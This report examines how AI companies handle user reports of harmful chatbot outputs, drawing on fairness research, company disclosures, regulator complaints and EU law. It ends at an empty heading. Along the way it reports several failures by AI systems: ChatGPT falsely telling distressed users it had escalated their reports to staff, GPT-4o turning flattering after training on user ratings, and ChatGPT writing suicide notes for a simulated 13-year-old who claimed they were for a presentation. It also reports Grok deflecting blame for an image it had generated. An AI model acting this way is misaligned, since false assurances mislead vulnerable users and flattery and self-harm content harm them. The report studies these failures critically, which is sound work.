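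Thibaut and Walker studied procedures in which a third party handled a dispute between two sides. A platform can fill that role when one user flags another's post. An AI company that reviews a report about its own model is both the third party and one of the two sides.

A company with a conflict of interest can still make correct decisions. Companies also want to find faults before customers leave, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But a user whose report leads to no action cannot tell whether the reviewer thought the report was mistaken or found it inconvenient.

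### Do people trust human reviewers more than automated ones?

A company might try to seem more impartial by changing who reviews user reports. Several experiments have compared reviewers, but all of them used people's posts rather than AI outputs.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove or keep controversial posts. Each participant saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users, though the researchers had picked the decisions at random. Participants rated each reviewer's legitimacy by answering five questions, such as whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. They then named the reviewers they found most and least trustworthy, and most and least impartial. Some named more than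 one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Reviewer | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

On the legitimacy scale, which had a range of 20 points, the expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. The other differences were not statistically significant. Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered much more. Those who fully agreed rated the reviewer about 7.4 points higher than those who fully disagreed.

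That is a problem for a company that rejects a report, because the user who sent it has already decided that the output was harmful. In earlier research, a fair procedure made the most difference to people who got a bad result. Pan and colleagues found no sign that the choice of reviewer mattered more to people who disagreed with the decision, but they may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

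Some participants noticed conflicts of interest. A quarter thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16% worried that an algorithm could contain the platform's biases. Only 2% said anything similar about expert panels. But among those who considered the expert panel the most impartial, 24% mentioned its training and knowledge, and only 8% mentioned its independence. If AI users think the same way, they may care more about whether a doctor reads their report of bad medical advice than about who pays the doctor.

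People may not consider the algorithm as impartial when it reviews AI reports. About half of the participants who chose it as most impartial said that it has no beliefs or agenda of its own, but in an AI report, the output under review also comes from an algorithm. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, the company's moderation software builds on its foundation models, the general-purpose models that also underlie its chatbot. If the chatbot misses the danger of combining ibuprofen with warfarin, an automated reviewer built on a similar model could easily miss it too.

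Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Common sense or censorship*, ran a much larger experiment, with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants saw that a human or an AI moderator had deleted a hateful or profane post. The type of moderator made no overall difference to ratings of fairness, legitimacy or trust. When the moderator gave no reason, participants rated the AI as slightly more transparent than the human (4.90 against 4.66), but this advantage disappeared when the moderator gave a specific reason.

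A general message that pointed to the community guidelines led to lower trust and lower perceived fairness of the outcome than no explanation did. The drop in perceived fairness occurred mostly when the moderator was an AI. An AI company that answers reports with a link to its policies might do better to send nothing. However, the participants were bystanders who had not reported the post themselves, and they saw the AI make a correct decision. People tend to judge algorithms harshly for mistakes, so an automated reviewer that wrongly rejected reports might lose their trust.

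In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) told each of 676 people that an AI, a human or both together had classified posts for hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Participants trusted the AI as much as the human, but this depended on which ideas about machines came to mind. According to Penn State, Molina suggested stressing human involvement to people with negative stereotypes of AI and accuracy to people with positive ones. Shim and Jhaver's flagging experiment also found no significant effect of naming a human or automated reviewer.

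Reviewers whom people trust equally can still reach different decisions. Aviv Barnoy compared how a platform's AI system, its professional moderators and its registered users judged the same real comments. The three applied different thresholds and may work best in combination, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate ‘toxic’ online content*. A company that moves reports from staff to software could therefore change its standard without intending to.

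### What companies disclose about their reviewers

*Inside content moderation* (Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, 2025) describes how social platforms divide moderation work between algorithms and people and outsource much of it. AI companies also use both software and people, but they disclose more about how they police users than about how they assess their models' answers.

At OpenAI, trained staff typically review violations that could lead to someone losing their account. Internal experts check the reviewers' work, and a person handles any appeal. These safeguards apply to content that users provide. For reported content, OpenAI mentions a Model Quality team, which may add filters to stop ChatGPT from using unreliable sources. Such filters would help with an answer based on a bad website, but OpenAI does not say in its reporting instructions who assesses dangerous advice that came from the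 model itself.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives a clearer account of the review process. Reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, judge whether responses in a subset of chats were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful. They also write better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. Google does not say in the notice whether the teams that review feedback are independent of those that build Gemini.

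Mistral refers only to "our team", and Anthropic does not identify its reviewers in its reporting instructions. None of the four companies describes in these documents what qualifies a reviewer to judge medical or psychological advice, so users who would prefer an expert cannot tell whether they will get one.

### A remedy the user cannot see

Removing a post protects people who have not yet seen it, but deleting an answer from a private chat does little because the only person who could see it has already read it. A useful remedy has to change the model's future answers, either to other people or to the same person.

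The company can add a filter that blocks certain answers, rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), or retrain the model. Each change affects many conversations, and the company may be responding to hundreds of reports as well as its own tests. So it often could not honestly tell one user that their report caused the change.

Users also cannot easily check for themselves whether anything has changed. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question 5% of the time, and a repair reduces this to 0.5%. A user who asks the question ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only safe answers before the repair (0.95¹⁰) and a 95% chance afterwards (0.995¹⁰). Ten safe answers are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. The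 user would need 59 safe answers in a row before the chance of getting them from the unrepaired model fell below 5%.

A user can check a platform's claim that it removed a reported post, but an AI company may only be able to say that its model is now less likely to give the reported answer, which the user has to take on trust.

### Three meanings of consistency

Randomness also complicates Leventhal's rule of consistency. A company may treat similar reports alike, its model may answer similar questions alike, and it may keep the same standards when it replaces one model with another. Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose people ask a chatbot what to do after missing a dose of epilepsy medicine:

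- Inconsistent treatment of reports: The chatbot tells two patients to double the next dose, and both report it. One reviewer upholds the first report, and another rejects the second, although the company's guidance has not changed.
- Inconsistent model behaviour: The chatbot tells one patient to double the dose and another to call a pharmacist. Reviewers uphold every report of the dangerous answer, but whether a patient receives it is a matter of luck.
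- Inconsistent standards across versions: Reviewers uphold every report about doubling the dose until the company releases a new model with looser guidance on medical answers. The new model always gives the advice, and reviewers now reject every report about it.

Leventhal's rule covers how reports are treated and the standards behind that treatment. Variation in the model's answers is a product fault, but it can also make the review unfair. A reviewer who tries the prompt again and gets a harmless answer may conclude that the user exaggerated. Anthropic's request for enough detail to reproduce a problem is sensible for engineers, but reproducing the problem is a risky way to test whether a report is true. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by judging the saved answer.

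Companies sometimes have good reason to change a standard, such as new medical advice. Users could accept the change if they knew about it, but a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. The update made the model more flattering, although OpenAI's published principles already discouraged flattery and had not changed.

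The high consistency ratings in Shim and Jhaver's experiment concerned only how flags were treated, so they do not show that users expect a model to give the same answer twice.

### When ratings train the model

On a social platform, a flag can lead to a decision about one post. A rating of an AI output can also become training data and affect answers to people who never saw the original. OpenAI explained how training on user ratings contributed to the flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025.

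The company first trains a model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and the company scores them with several reward signals. These may measure whether a response is correct, safe or popular with users. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the model's behaviour depends on how much weight the company gives each signal.

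For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a candid response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

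| Weight on main signal and ratings | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Everyone's opinion is the same in both rows, but the company now trains the model to flatter. The users who pressed thumbs-up may have wanted only a pleasant answer to their own question.

OpenAI ran no test for flattery before the release. Two days after the release, it changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and then restored the previous version. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

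Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials go well. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. The episode shows that more user input can make a product worse if the company misinterprets it. It does not show that training on ratings always produces flattery, because OpenAI has not published figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

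### Having a say without being heard

A rating that goes straight into training may influence a model without anyone reading it. By contrast, students in the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley valued being heard even after the goal was set, when they could no longer influence it.

People may value voice because it gives them influence or because it shows them respect, and a rating offers less of both. One thumbs-down among millions has a negligible effect on the model, and users get little respect if no one at the company knows what they think. Users as a group may still have great influence, as the flattering update showed.

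The group's average can also hide disagreement. Frik and colleagues describe a survey by Kirk and others in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models, and the average scores concealed the preferences of minority groups. A company that trains on such averages could collect opinions from everyone and still break Leventhal's rule of representativeness. Frik and colleagues also cite Cooper and Zafiroglu, who analyzed ChatGPT's feedback form and concluded that it encourages quick comments on performance and discourages discussion among users.

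People may not need a human listener, however. Molina and Sundar found that participants who could give feedback to the moderating algorithm trusted it more because they felt more in control. Users might respond the same way when software sorts and summarises their comments. But Molina and Sundar measured trust in a moderation system, and users who learned that no person had read their account of a suicidal crisis might react very differently.

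### What a report reveals about the user

Reporting a chatbot usually means handing over a private conversation, whereas flagging a public post shows the platform little that it could not already see.

A report can override a privacy setting. Gemini users can turn off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats to their account, but if they then send feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats. Someone who asks about a rash in the morning and reports a bad recipe in the evening may send Google both conversations. Deleting the chats later does not delete copies that reviewers have already seen.

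Feedback can also change what a company may do with its customers' work. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, the company does not directly use material in its research tool, Gemini Notebook, to train its foundation models unless the user gives feedback. Anthropic has a similar exception for its commercial products. An employee who reports a harmful summary of a client's documents could therefore make those documents available for training.

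Google's human reviewers do not read material from people who use Gemini Notebook through a work or school account, even when those people send a thumbs-down, and Google does not train models on it. This protects users' privacy, but it also means reviewers cannot check a disputed answer against the user's documents.

Mistral promises not to share reporting users' contact details with third parties, and Google disconnects the feedback from the user's account before reviewers see it. But removing a name gives limited protection when the conversation describes someone's job, family and illness.

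Most of the 13 eBay users whom Frik and colleagues interviewed were not very worried about sending feedback under their own identity. Some thought it was useful because the company could ask them follow-up questions. Only two mentioned that a report might include information they had not typed, such as their location or purchase history. But all 13 were discussing shopping tools. OpenAI has acknowledged that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and those people have more to lose from being identified.

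### Where AI users have the advantage

One interviewee was insulted after flagging a post, and fear of similar insults may keep other people from reporting. A user who reports a chatbot's private answer has no human author to fear.

False reports of AI outputs also do less damage to other people. Fan groups can use flags to silence their rivals, but a false report about a private answer does not remove anyone's post or account. A company can act cautiously on a doubtful report without taking away someone's right to speak. It still has to avoid making the model refuse reasonable questions and guard against groups that coordinate their ratings to influence training.

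AI companies may also have better evidence than social media platforms. A moderator who sees an insulting post may not know whether the two people are friends, while a reviewer at an AI company can often read the whole exchange that led to the reported answer. But the user has to disclose that exchange, which makes reporting more burdensome.

Finally, an AI company has more control over the source of the harm than a platform does. A platform that removes a post about a false cancer cure has to find every copy, and people who believe in the cure can post it again. An AI company that corrects its model's answer can protect everyone who later asks about the cure, unless an update brings the mistake back.

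## How do AI companies treat the reports they receive?

AI companies publish little about what happens to user reports, and nobody seems to have followed a large sample of them from submission to decision. The most direct evidence is a test in which OpenAI answered one of 20 reports. Other accounts come from interviews, a lawsuit and complaints to regulators, in which people said they could not reach a company or felt blamed when they did. People with bad experiences have more reason to come forward, so these accounts don't show how common such problems are.

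### Twenty reports from a simulated 13-year-old

In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin. They held one conversation about self-harm and suicide and another about eating disorders. ChatGPT was sometimes reluctant to answer, so in some prompts they claimed the material was for a presentation. Its answers included fictional suicide notes, instructions for very low-calorie diets, and a list of things Mimi might consider when choosing when and where to die.

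The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one through OpenAI's web form, choosing violence and self-harm as the reason. They checked Mimi's inbox for two weeks and found one email from OpenAI, sent seven days after the reports. It did not identify which report it was about, and according to CCDH it neither addressed the harmful answers nor gave Mimi any way to respond. OpenAI tells people who use the form to expect an acknowledgement, but Mimi received none for the other 19 reports.

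The test measured replies, so it cannot show whether OpenAI acted. Staff may have read all 20 reports and improved ChatGPT without telling Mimi, read none of them, or decided that a fictional note for a school presentation broke no rule. An outcome notice would have let Mimi know which of these happened.

Twenty reports from one account are also weaker evidence than 20 reports from different people. Even if the reports had been independent, one reply in 20 would be compatible with a true reply rate between almost zero and 25%. They all arrived on the same day and concerned only two conversations, so a reviewer could reasonably have treated them as one case and sent one reply. That might explain why the email did not identify a particular report, although Mimi had no way of knowing whether this had happened.

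As a campaign group, CCDH has an interest in a striking result. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that CCDH released the findings while the European Commission was deciding whether to put ChatGPT under stricter rules. CCDH's account of the test includes no comment from OpenAI. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with an adult's account or with another company, although doing so would take few resources.

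A staff shortage could explain the silence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. But that group reviews conversations, so its backlog does not show that user reports are also delayed.

### Reports that never reach the company

CCDH's researchers knew where to send their reports. Some of the eBay users Frik and colleagues interviewed wanted to report a serious problem to the chatbot itself. People who tried this with ChatGPT in 2025 received false assurances.

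In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced a man called Allan Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. After nearly a month he realised that none of it was true, and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally" and assured Brooks that OpenAI would review it. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a critical alert. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who read the transcripts with Brooks's permission, says these promises were false.

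Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* includes a similar complaint from a subscriber in Pennsylvania, who had asked ChatGPT to save some writing about an illness. ChatGPT claimed it had passed the problem to human support staff and was contacting them every hour. The subscriber waited for help, but ChatGPT later admitted it had contacted nobody.

Users like these may believe they have filed a report when the company has received nothing, and may then blame the company for ignoring them. A false promise also breaks Leventhal's rule of ethicality, even if no employee intended to deceive anyone. But both conversations took place in spring 2025, and two cases cannot show how often ChatGPT made such promises or whether newer models still make them.

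Other people complained to the government. Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain about a year of ChatGPT complaints made to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. There were 93, some about subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites. In March 2025, a mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. OpenAI does list one on *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page for European users, but a parent in Utah would have little reason to look there.

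FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes a larger set of about 200 complaints in an FTC database, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies. In one, a Claude subscriber said they had contacted Anthropic repeatedly about usage limits and received no answer. This complaint was about customer service rather than a harmful output, but it suggests that reports about safety are not the only ones that go unanswered. The two sets of complaints probably overlap, and neither Gizmodo nor FedScoop could verify them.

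ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Gizmodo published its article, so 93 complaints is a tiny number. It is a poor measure of how many people ChatGPT harmed, because few of them would think of writing to the FTC. Those who do may not get an answer there either, because the FTC uses complaints to spot trends and decide what to investigate, and does not respond to each one.

### Replies that blame the user

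A company's reply to a report can make matters worse. In November 2025, Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 people who had used chatbots as companions for four months to five years (*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 2026). A few had tried to report harmful experiences to the companies and said they were met with deflection, blame or silence.

One participant had used a companion from the app Nomi.AI to work through emotions, until it began to bring up a sexual fetish. The user tried for two or three weeks to stop it, then deleted the companion. The user said that when people raised such problems in the company's forums, the lead developer suggested that they must have said something to prompt the behaviour, or had perhaps wanted it. The user also accused the company of deleting negative posts and blocking people who asked questions in good faith. Another participant left Nomi.AI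 because its developers became confrontational with people who posted genuine problems.

A third participant contacted Replika, a rival app, and got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested that the participant had probably tried to jailbreak the chatbot. A fourth filed a disability rights complaint with OpenAI after ChatGPT's tone suddenly changed when its safety system reacted to the participant expressing feelings. More than a month later, OpenAI had not replied.

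AI companies can blame users who report harmful outputs in a way that social platforms usually can't, because the user wrote half of the conversation. The Nomi.AI developer's question may have been sincere, since companion chatbots adapt to their users and earlier messages are an obvious place to look for the cause of a problem. But the developer also had an interest in finding the cause there, and a user who has just received unwanted sexual messages is likely to hear the question as an accusation. The company could more easily ask it fairly after accepting that the output was harmful, whoever prompted it.

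The interviews are weak evidence about companies in general. Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, whose members are unusually attached to the products. They also chose to accept participants' accounts without checking them with the companies. Some of the exchanges took place in public forums, where a developer may be more defensive than a reviewer answering a private report.

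### Grok's sexualised images

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. They tagged Grok in a post with the picture, and Grok publicly posted the altered version. Musk's companies ran both the image generator and the network, so they could have removed the pictures and stopped Grok from producing more.

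According to heise online's *X fails to intervene*, one image was still online more than 24 hours after users wrote that they had reported it, although heise could not confirm the reports. Grok told the woman in the picture that it could not create images of real people without their consent. It acknowledged the mistake only when shown the image, and then said X's moderators were responsible for deleting it.

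Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month. According to The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI*, she alleges that users had Grok produce many sexual images of her, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. She reported several to X, which replied by email that it had found no violation. Much of the material stayed up for more than seven days.

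She also alleges retaliation. North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports her claim that X cancelled her paid subscription, removed her verification mark and stopped her from earning money through her account. Asked about the allegations, xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies". It also countersued, arguing that she had agreed to bring any lawsuit in Texas.

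The two news reports disagree about who promised St. Clair that images of her would not be allowed without her consent. The Associated Press says X made the promise after first rejecting her reports. The Independent, working from the lawsuit, attributes it to Grok. If Grok made it, St. Clair, like Allan Brooks, received an assurance from a chatbot, and possibly nobody at the company had approved it.

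St. Clair is not typical of users who report AI outputs, since she has a million followers and a personal dispute with the company's owner. But if her claims are accurate, people who report outputs can face retaliation, at least when the company also controls an account they depend on.

The day before she sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, at least in places where that is illegal. By then there had been an international outcry, and regulators in California and Britain had opened investigations. Public pressure also came before the fix to the flattering version of ChatGPT.

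Few of the people affected seem to have gone to regulators. Complaints about sexualised Grok images to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, rose "from almost none to several" within a couple of weeks, and eSafety wrote to X to ask about safeguards. A regulator that waited for many complaints would have missed the problem, even though it was already international news.

### What companies disclose

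Transparency is the easiest of the three criteria to check, because anyone can read a feedback form. Frik and colleagues inspected popular products and found that in most of them, users could not tell who would see their feedback, whether the company would train a model on it, or whether the whole conversation would be sent with it. Companies that did explain this usually did so only after the user had clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, when the rating had sometimes already been sent. Links offering more information mostly led to general policies that rarely covered feedback.

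Some products had no options for reporting harm, bias or offensive content, and some others put them below the top level of the menu. A few products had a "Report" button in a different place from the feedback form, so a user who opened the form might never learn the button existed. The mobile and web versions of a product also differed, often for no obvious reason. Some companies accepted feedback on their websites but not in their apps, and some left the privacy notice out of the mobile version.

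Frik and colleagues looked for common design problems but did not measure how widespread each was. They sampled mainly popular products, many from large companies, and smaller developers may do worse. The published screenshots date from March 2025, so some of the forms may have changed.

Companies disclose even less about how many reports they receive and what results from them. The clearest figures for a chatbot come from Google, which gave them to eSafety after the regulator formally demanded information. Between April 2023 and February 2024, Google received 258 user reports of suspected dangerous content generated by Gemini, and 86 of suspected child sexual abuse material. eSafety first described all 258 as reports of terrorist or violent extremist material, but later corrected this to say they also covered other dangerous content.

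That is about 23 reports of dangerous content a month. The number could be low because Gemini rarely produced such material, because people who asked for it did not want to report it, or because users did not know how. Google could not tell eSafety how many of the reports it had confirmed. In the same inquiry, WhatsApp took about a day on average to respond to user reports of terrorist or extremist material, Reddit 1.3 days and Threads 2.5 days. eSafety's summary includes no response time for Gemini.

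OpenAI's figures on reports from users are harder to find than some of its other figures. Its *Trust & transparency* page prominently shows that the company made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also shows how often governments asked for user data. The page has no comparable headline figure for reports from users, so readers have to look in the spreadsheets that accompany OpenAI's annual reports for the European Union.

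In the spreadsheets, OpenAI sorts reports by the category the user chose, not the one its reviewers settled on. It also calculates the typical handling time for a broad category as the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 reports and a median of 72 hours, while two others have 10 reports each and medians of 1 hour and 2 hours. The published figure for the category would be 2 hours, although about half the reports took three days or more. OpenAI discloses this method, but a reader who saw only the final figure could easily be misled.

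OpenAI's explanatory letter does not separate reports about what ChatGPT wrote from reports about what people published through its services, so readers cannot tell from the total how the company treats someone like Mimi.

Researchers have learned more from what users say in public. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots. Unreliable answers were the most common problem, but the next most prominent concerns varied by product and included safety and fairness for OpenAI's models and privacy for Gemini. If companies published the reports they receive in similar categories, outsiders could see whether users report the same problems they discuss on Reddit.

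### Whether companies treat similar reports alike

There is almost no evidence on whether companies treat similar reports consistently. Several of CCDH's 20 reports concerned similar answers, but only one report received a reply, so there was nothing to compare. Google's inability to count its confirmed reports also raises doubt about consistency, because a company without a record of its decisions would find it hard to check whether two reviewers had treated the same kind of output differently.

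On its *UK Online Safety Act* page, OpenAI commits to reviewing material from trusted flaggers (organisations with a recognised role in reporting harmful content) against the same policies as everyone else's reports. That would satisfy Leventhal's rule for the standard of review. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show whether trusted flaggers get faster reviews or fuller replies.

The University of Chicago Data Science Institute describes a study of a related issue, how generative AI tools block content. Lan Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how those tools block content. Users complained that identical requests could get different results, sometimes apparently depending on the account. Explanations for blocks were often generic, and appeals could be very slow.

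These complaints are about filters that block prompts or answers, not reviews of harmful outputs, and people are more likely to post about a puzzling refusal than a sensible one. Still, the filters are the closest many users get to seeing a company apply its rules. Someone who has seen a filter block a harmless story and then allow it may expect reports to be handled just as inconsistently. The companies' written policies would do little to reassure them, since few of the 14 tools had policies that clearly explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

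### Whether users feel heard

Most companies give users some way to object, but forms can discourage people from doing so. Frik and colleagues asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to evaluate the feedback tools of several products. Some thought an "Other" category without a text box implied that the company wanted only predictable answers. Both employees and users found a small text box less inviting because it suggested that the company expected a short reply.

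The researchers worked with eBay to design a feedback tool with a thumb rating, a list of problems specific to generative AI and an optional text box. Some participants had doubted that anyone would act on their feedback, but those who tried the tool said that having one made for AI features made them more confident that eBay paid attention and would try to resolve problems. Several thought their feedback was more likely to be useful if they could choose a category, which would send it to the right team, and also explain the details in their own words.

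This fits the research on voice, but it is evidence about first impressions. The participants were paid eBay customers aged 36 to 70, more than half of whom had used the site for over 15 years. The study had no comparison group that used an ordinary form, and no participant sent a real report and waited for an answer.

People with more serious complaints wanted more than a better form could provide. One of the FTC complaints came from a user in Virginia who had stayed awake for more than 24 hours because ChatGPT's stories had made them afraid of being murdered. The user asked for immediate contact from a human representative, written acknowledgement that the harm was real, and compensation. They also asked OpenAI to treat the complaint as "a formal harm report" rather than feedback.

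## What does the law require companies to tell people who report?

Few laws require an AI company to answer someone who reports a harmful output. In the European Union, people who report illegal posts on social media have a right to an acknowledgement, a decision and an appeal, but it is unclear whether these rights cover chatbot outputs. China has a broader rule for chatbots. California requires the largest developers to send updates to certain employees who report dangers, but not to users who do so.

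### Rights of people who report a post in the EU

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers companies that carry, store or search other people's information. A hosting service, such as a cloud storage company, stores information that its users provide. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public.

Under Article 16, every hosting service must let anyone report content they consider illegal. If the person leaves an email address, the company must confirm that the report arrived, then tell them what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated tools to process the report or reach the decision. It must do all this "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days.

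Article 16 does not require the company to explain its decision to the person who reported the content, but Article 17 requires it to give a detailed explanation to users whose content it restricts. A user whose post is removed learns which rule he broke and what facts the platform relied on, while someone whose report is rejected may learn only that the post stays up. A fair procedure tends to matter most to people who get a bad result, as the reporter does when the post stays up.

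A person who reports can get reasons by complaining. Under Article 20, online platforms must give people at least six months to challenge a decision for free. The platform must give reasons for its answer, and qualified staff must supervise the decision, so software cannot decide alone. If the person still disagrees, they can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee. This body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its members' pay cannot depend on the result, which satisfies Leventhal's rule of bias suppression better than an internal review could, but the platform does not have to follow the body's decision. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 unless their platforms are very large.

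Some AI companies' reporting procedures closely resemble these rules. A notice under Article 16 should include reasons, the exact location of the content and, except in cases of child sexual abuse, a name and email address. Mistral's form asks for the same details and makes the same exception. Anthropic's right to ignore people who keep sending unfounded notices resembles Article 23, which covers online platforms. Both companies seem to have designed these parts of their procedures for published illegal content, which may be why the forms are poorly suited to reporting bad advice in a private chat.

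### Does a chatbot host its own answers?

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a neighbour has a conviction for fraud. If the user posts the claim on a social network, the neighbour can report it under Article 16, because the network is storing something a user provided. If the claim stays in the private chat, the company is storing text its own model generated, and it is hard to argue that the user "provided" that text by asking the question.

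*Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that ChatGPT's search feature counts as hosting because it stores users' feedback and uses it to personalise results. This is a weak basis for a right to report answers, because storing feedback may make OpenAI the host of that feedback, but the harmful answer still came from the model.

The case for calling the service an online platform is stronger when a user publishes a conversation through a link, because the user has asked the company to store it and show it to others. Even then, Articles 20 and 21 might not apply, because a service is not an online platform if public sharing is only a minor feature that depends on another service, like the comments section of an online newspaper.

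Article 15 requires hosting services to publish how many reports they receive and how long they typically take to act on them. OpenAI publishes such figures for the EU, so it seems to accept that at least part of its business is hosting. That does not settle whether private answers count as hosting.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number who use ChatGPT's search feature at 159.1 million.

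The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has four months, until January 2027, to meet the additional duties. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* gives the deadline as the end of December and reports that OpenAI was preparing to comply. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue.

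Lawyers had debated whether an AI assistant could be a search engine, according to Slaughter and May. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission decided that ChatGPT fits because it can search the web, and called it a "hybrid service". But ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, though OpenAI may have to assess that function's risks anyway because it is related to search. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages.

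The designation brings several new duties:

- OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to minors, health and fundamental rights, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Slaughter and May explain that it must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.
- It must pay for an independent audit each year and set up a compliance team separate from the rest of its operations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.
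- It must give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks and its efforts to reduce them.
- It must publish a short, clear summary of its terms, including the remedies available to users.

None of these duties requires OpenAI to acknowledge a report, explain a decision or hear an appeal. Articles 16 and 20 apply to hosting services and online platforms, and designation as a search engine does not make ChatGPT either of these. The Commission designated Reddit as a very large online platform on the same day, so people who report an illegal post there can expect a decision and a chance to appeal. ChatGPT's designation does not entitle people who report an illegal answer to either.

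ChatGPT users do have a weaker right that predates it. Under Article 12, search engines and other intermediary services must give users a quick way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. This could help people like Allan Brooks, who asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI and was falsely told it would. But Article 12 does not guarantee that the company will review the complaint.

The new duties could also help users indirectly. If a hundred people report the same dangerous diet advice, their reports are evidence of a risk to health that OpenAI may have to reduce, even if it answers none of them. Researchers might also obtain data on how OpenAI handles reports if they can show that the data is relevant to one of the risks the Act covers.

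### Illegal answers and harmful ones

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member state. This includes terrorist content, illegal hate speech and private images shared without consent. A chatbot's mistaken advice that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin could kill someone, but it probably does not count as illegal content.

Even if Article 16 covered chatbot answers, it would not give a patient who reported this one as dangerous but not illegal a right to a reply. The invented 13-year-old would have no right to a reply to the 20 reports to OpenAI either, unless they alleged that the answers were illegal. A user who wants a reply therefore has a reason to claim that the answer is illegal. That favours people who know some law, or are willing to guess, over people who can describe the harm accurately but don't know whether it is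 illegal. Anyone who submits a notice must also confirm that they believe it is accurate and complete, which may put off people who have doubts.

The Act requires companies to reply individually only to people who report illegal content. The duty to assess risks is broader because it includes physical and mental well-being. The Act therefore treats harmful but lawful answers as a risk to assess across the whole service, much as health agencies look for patterns in vaccine side effects.

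### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

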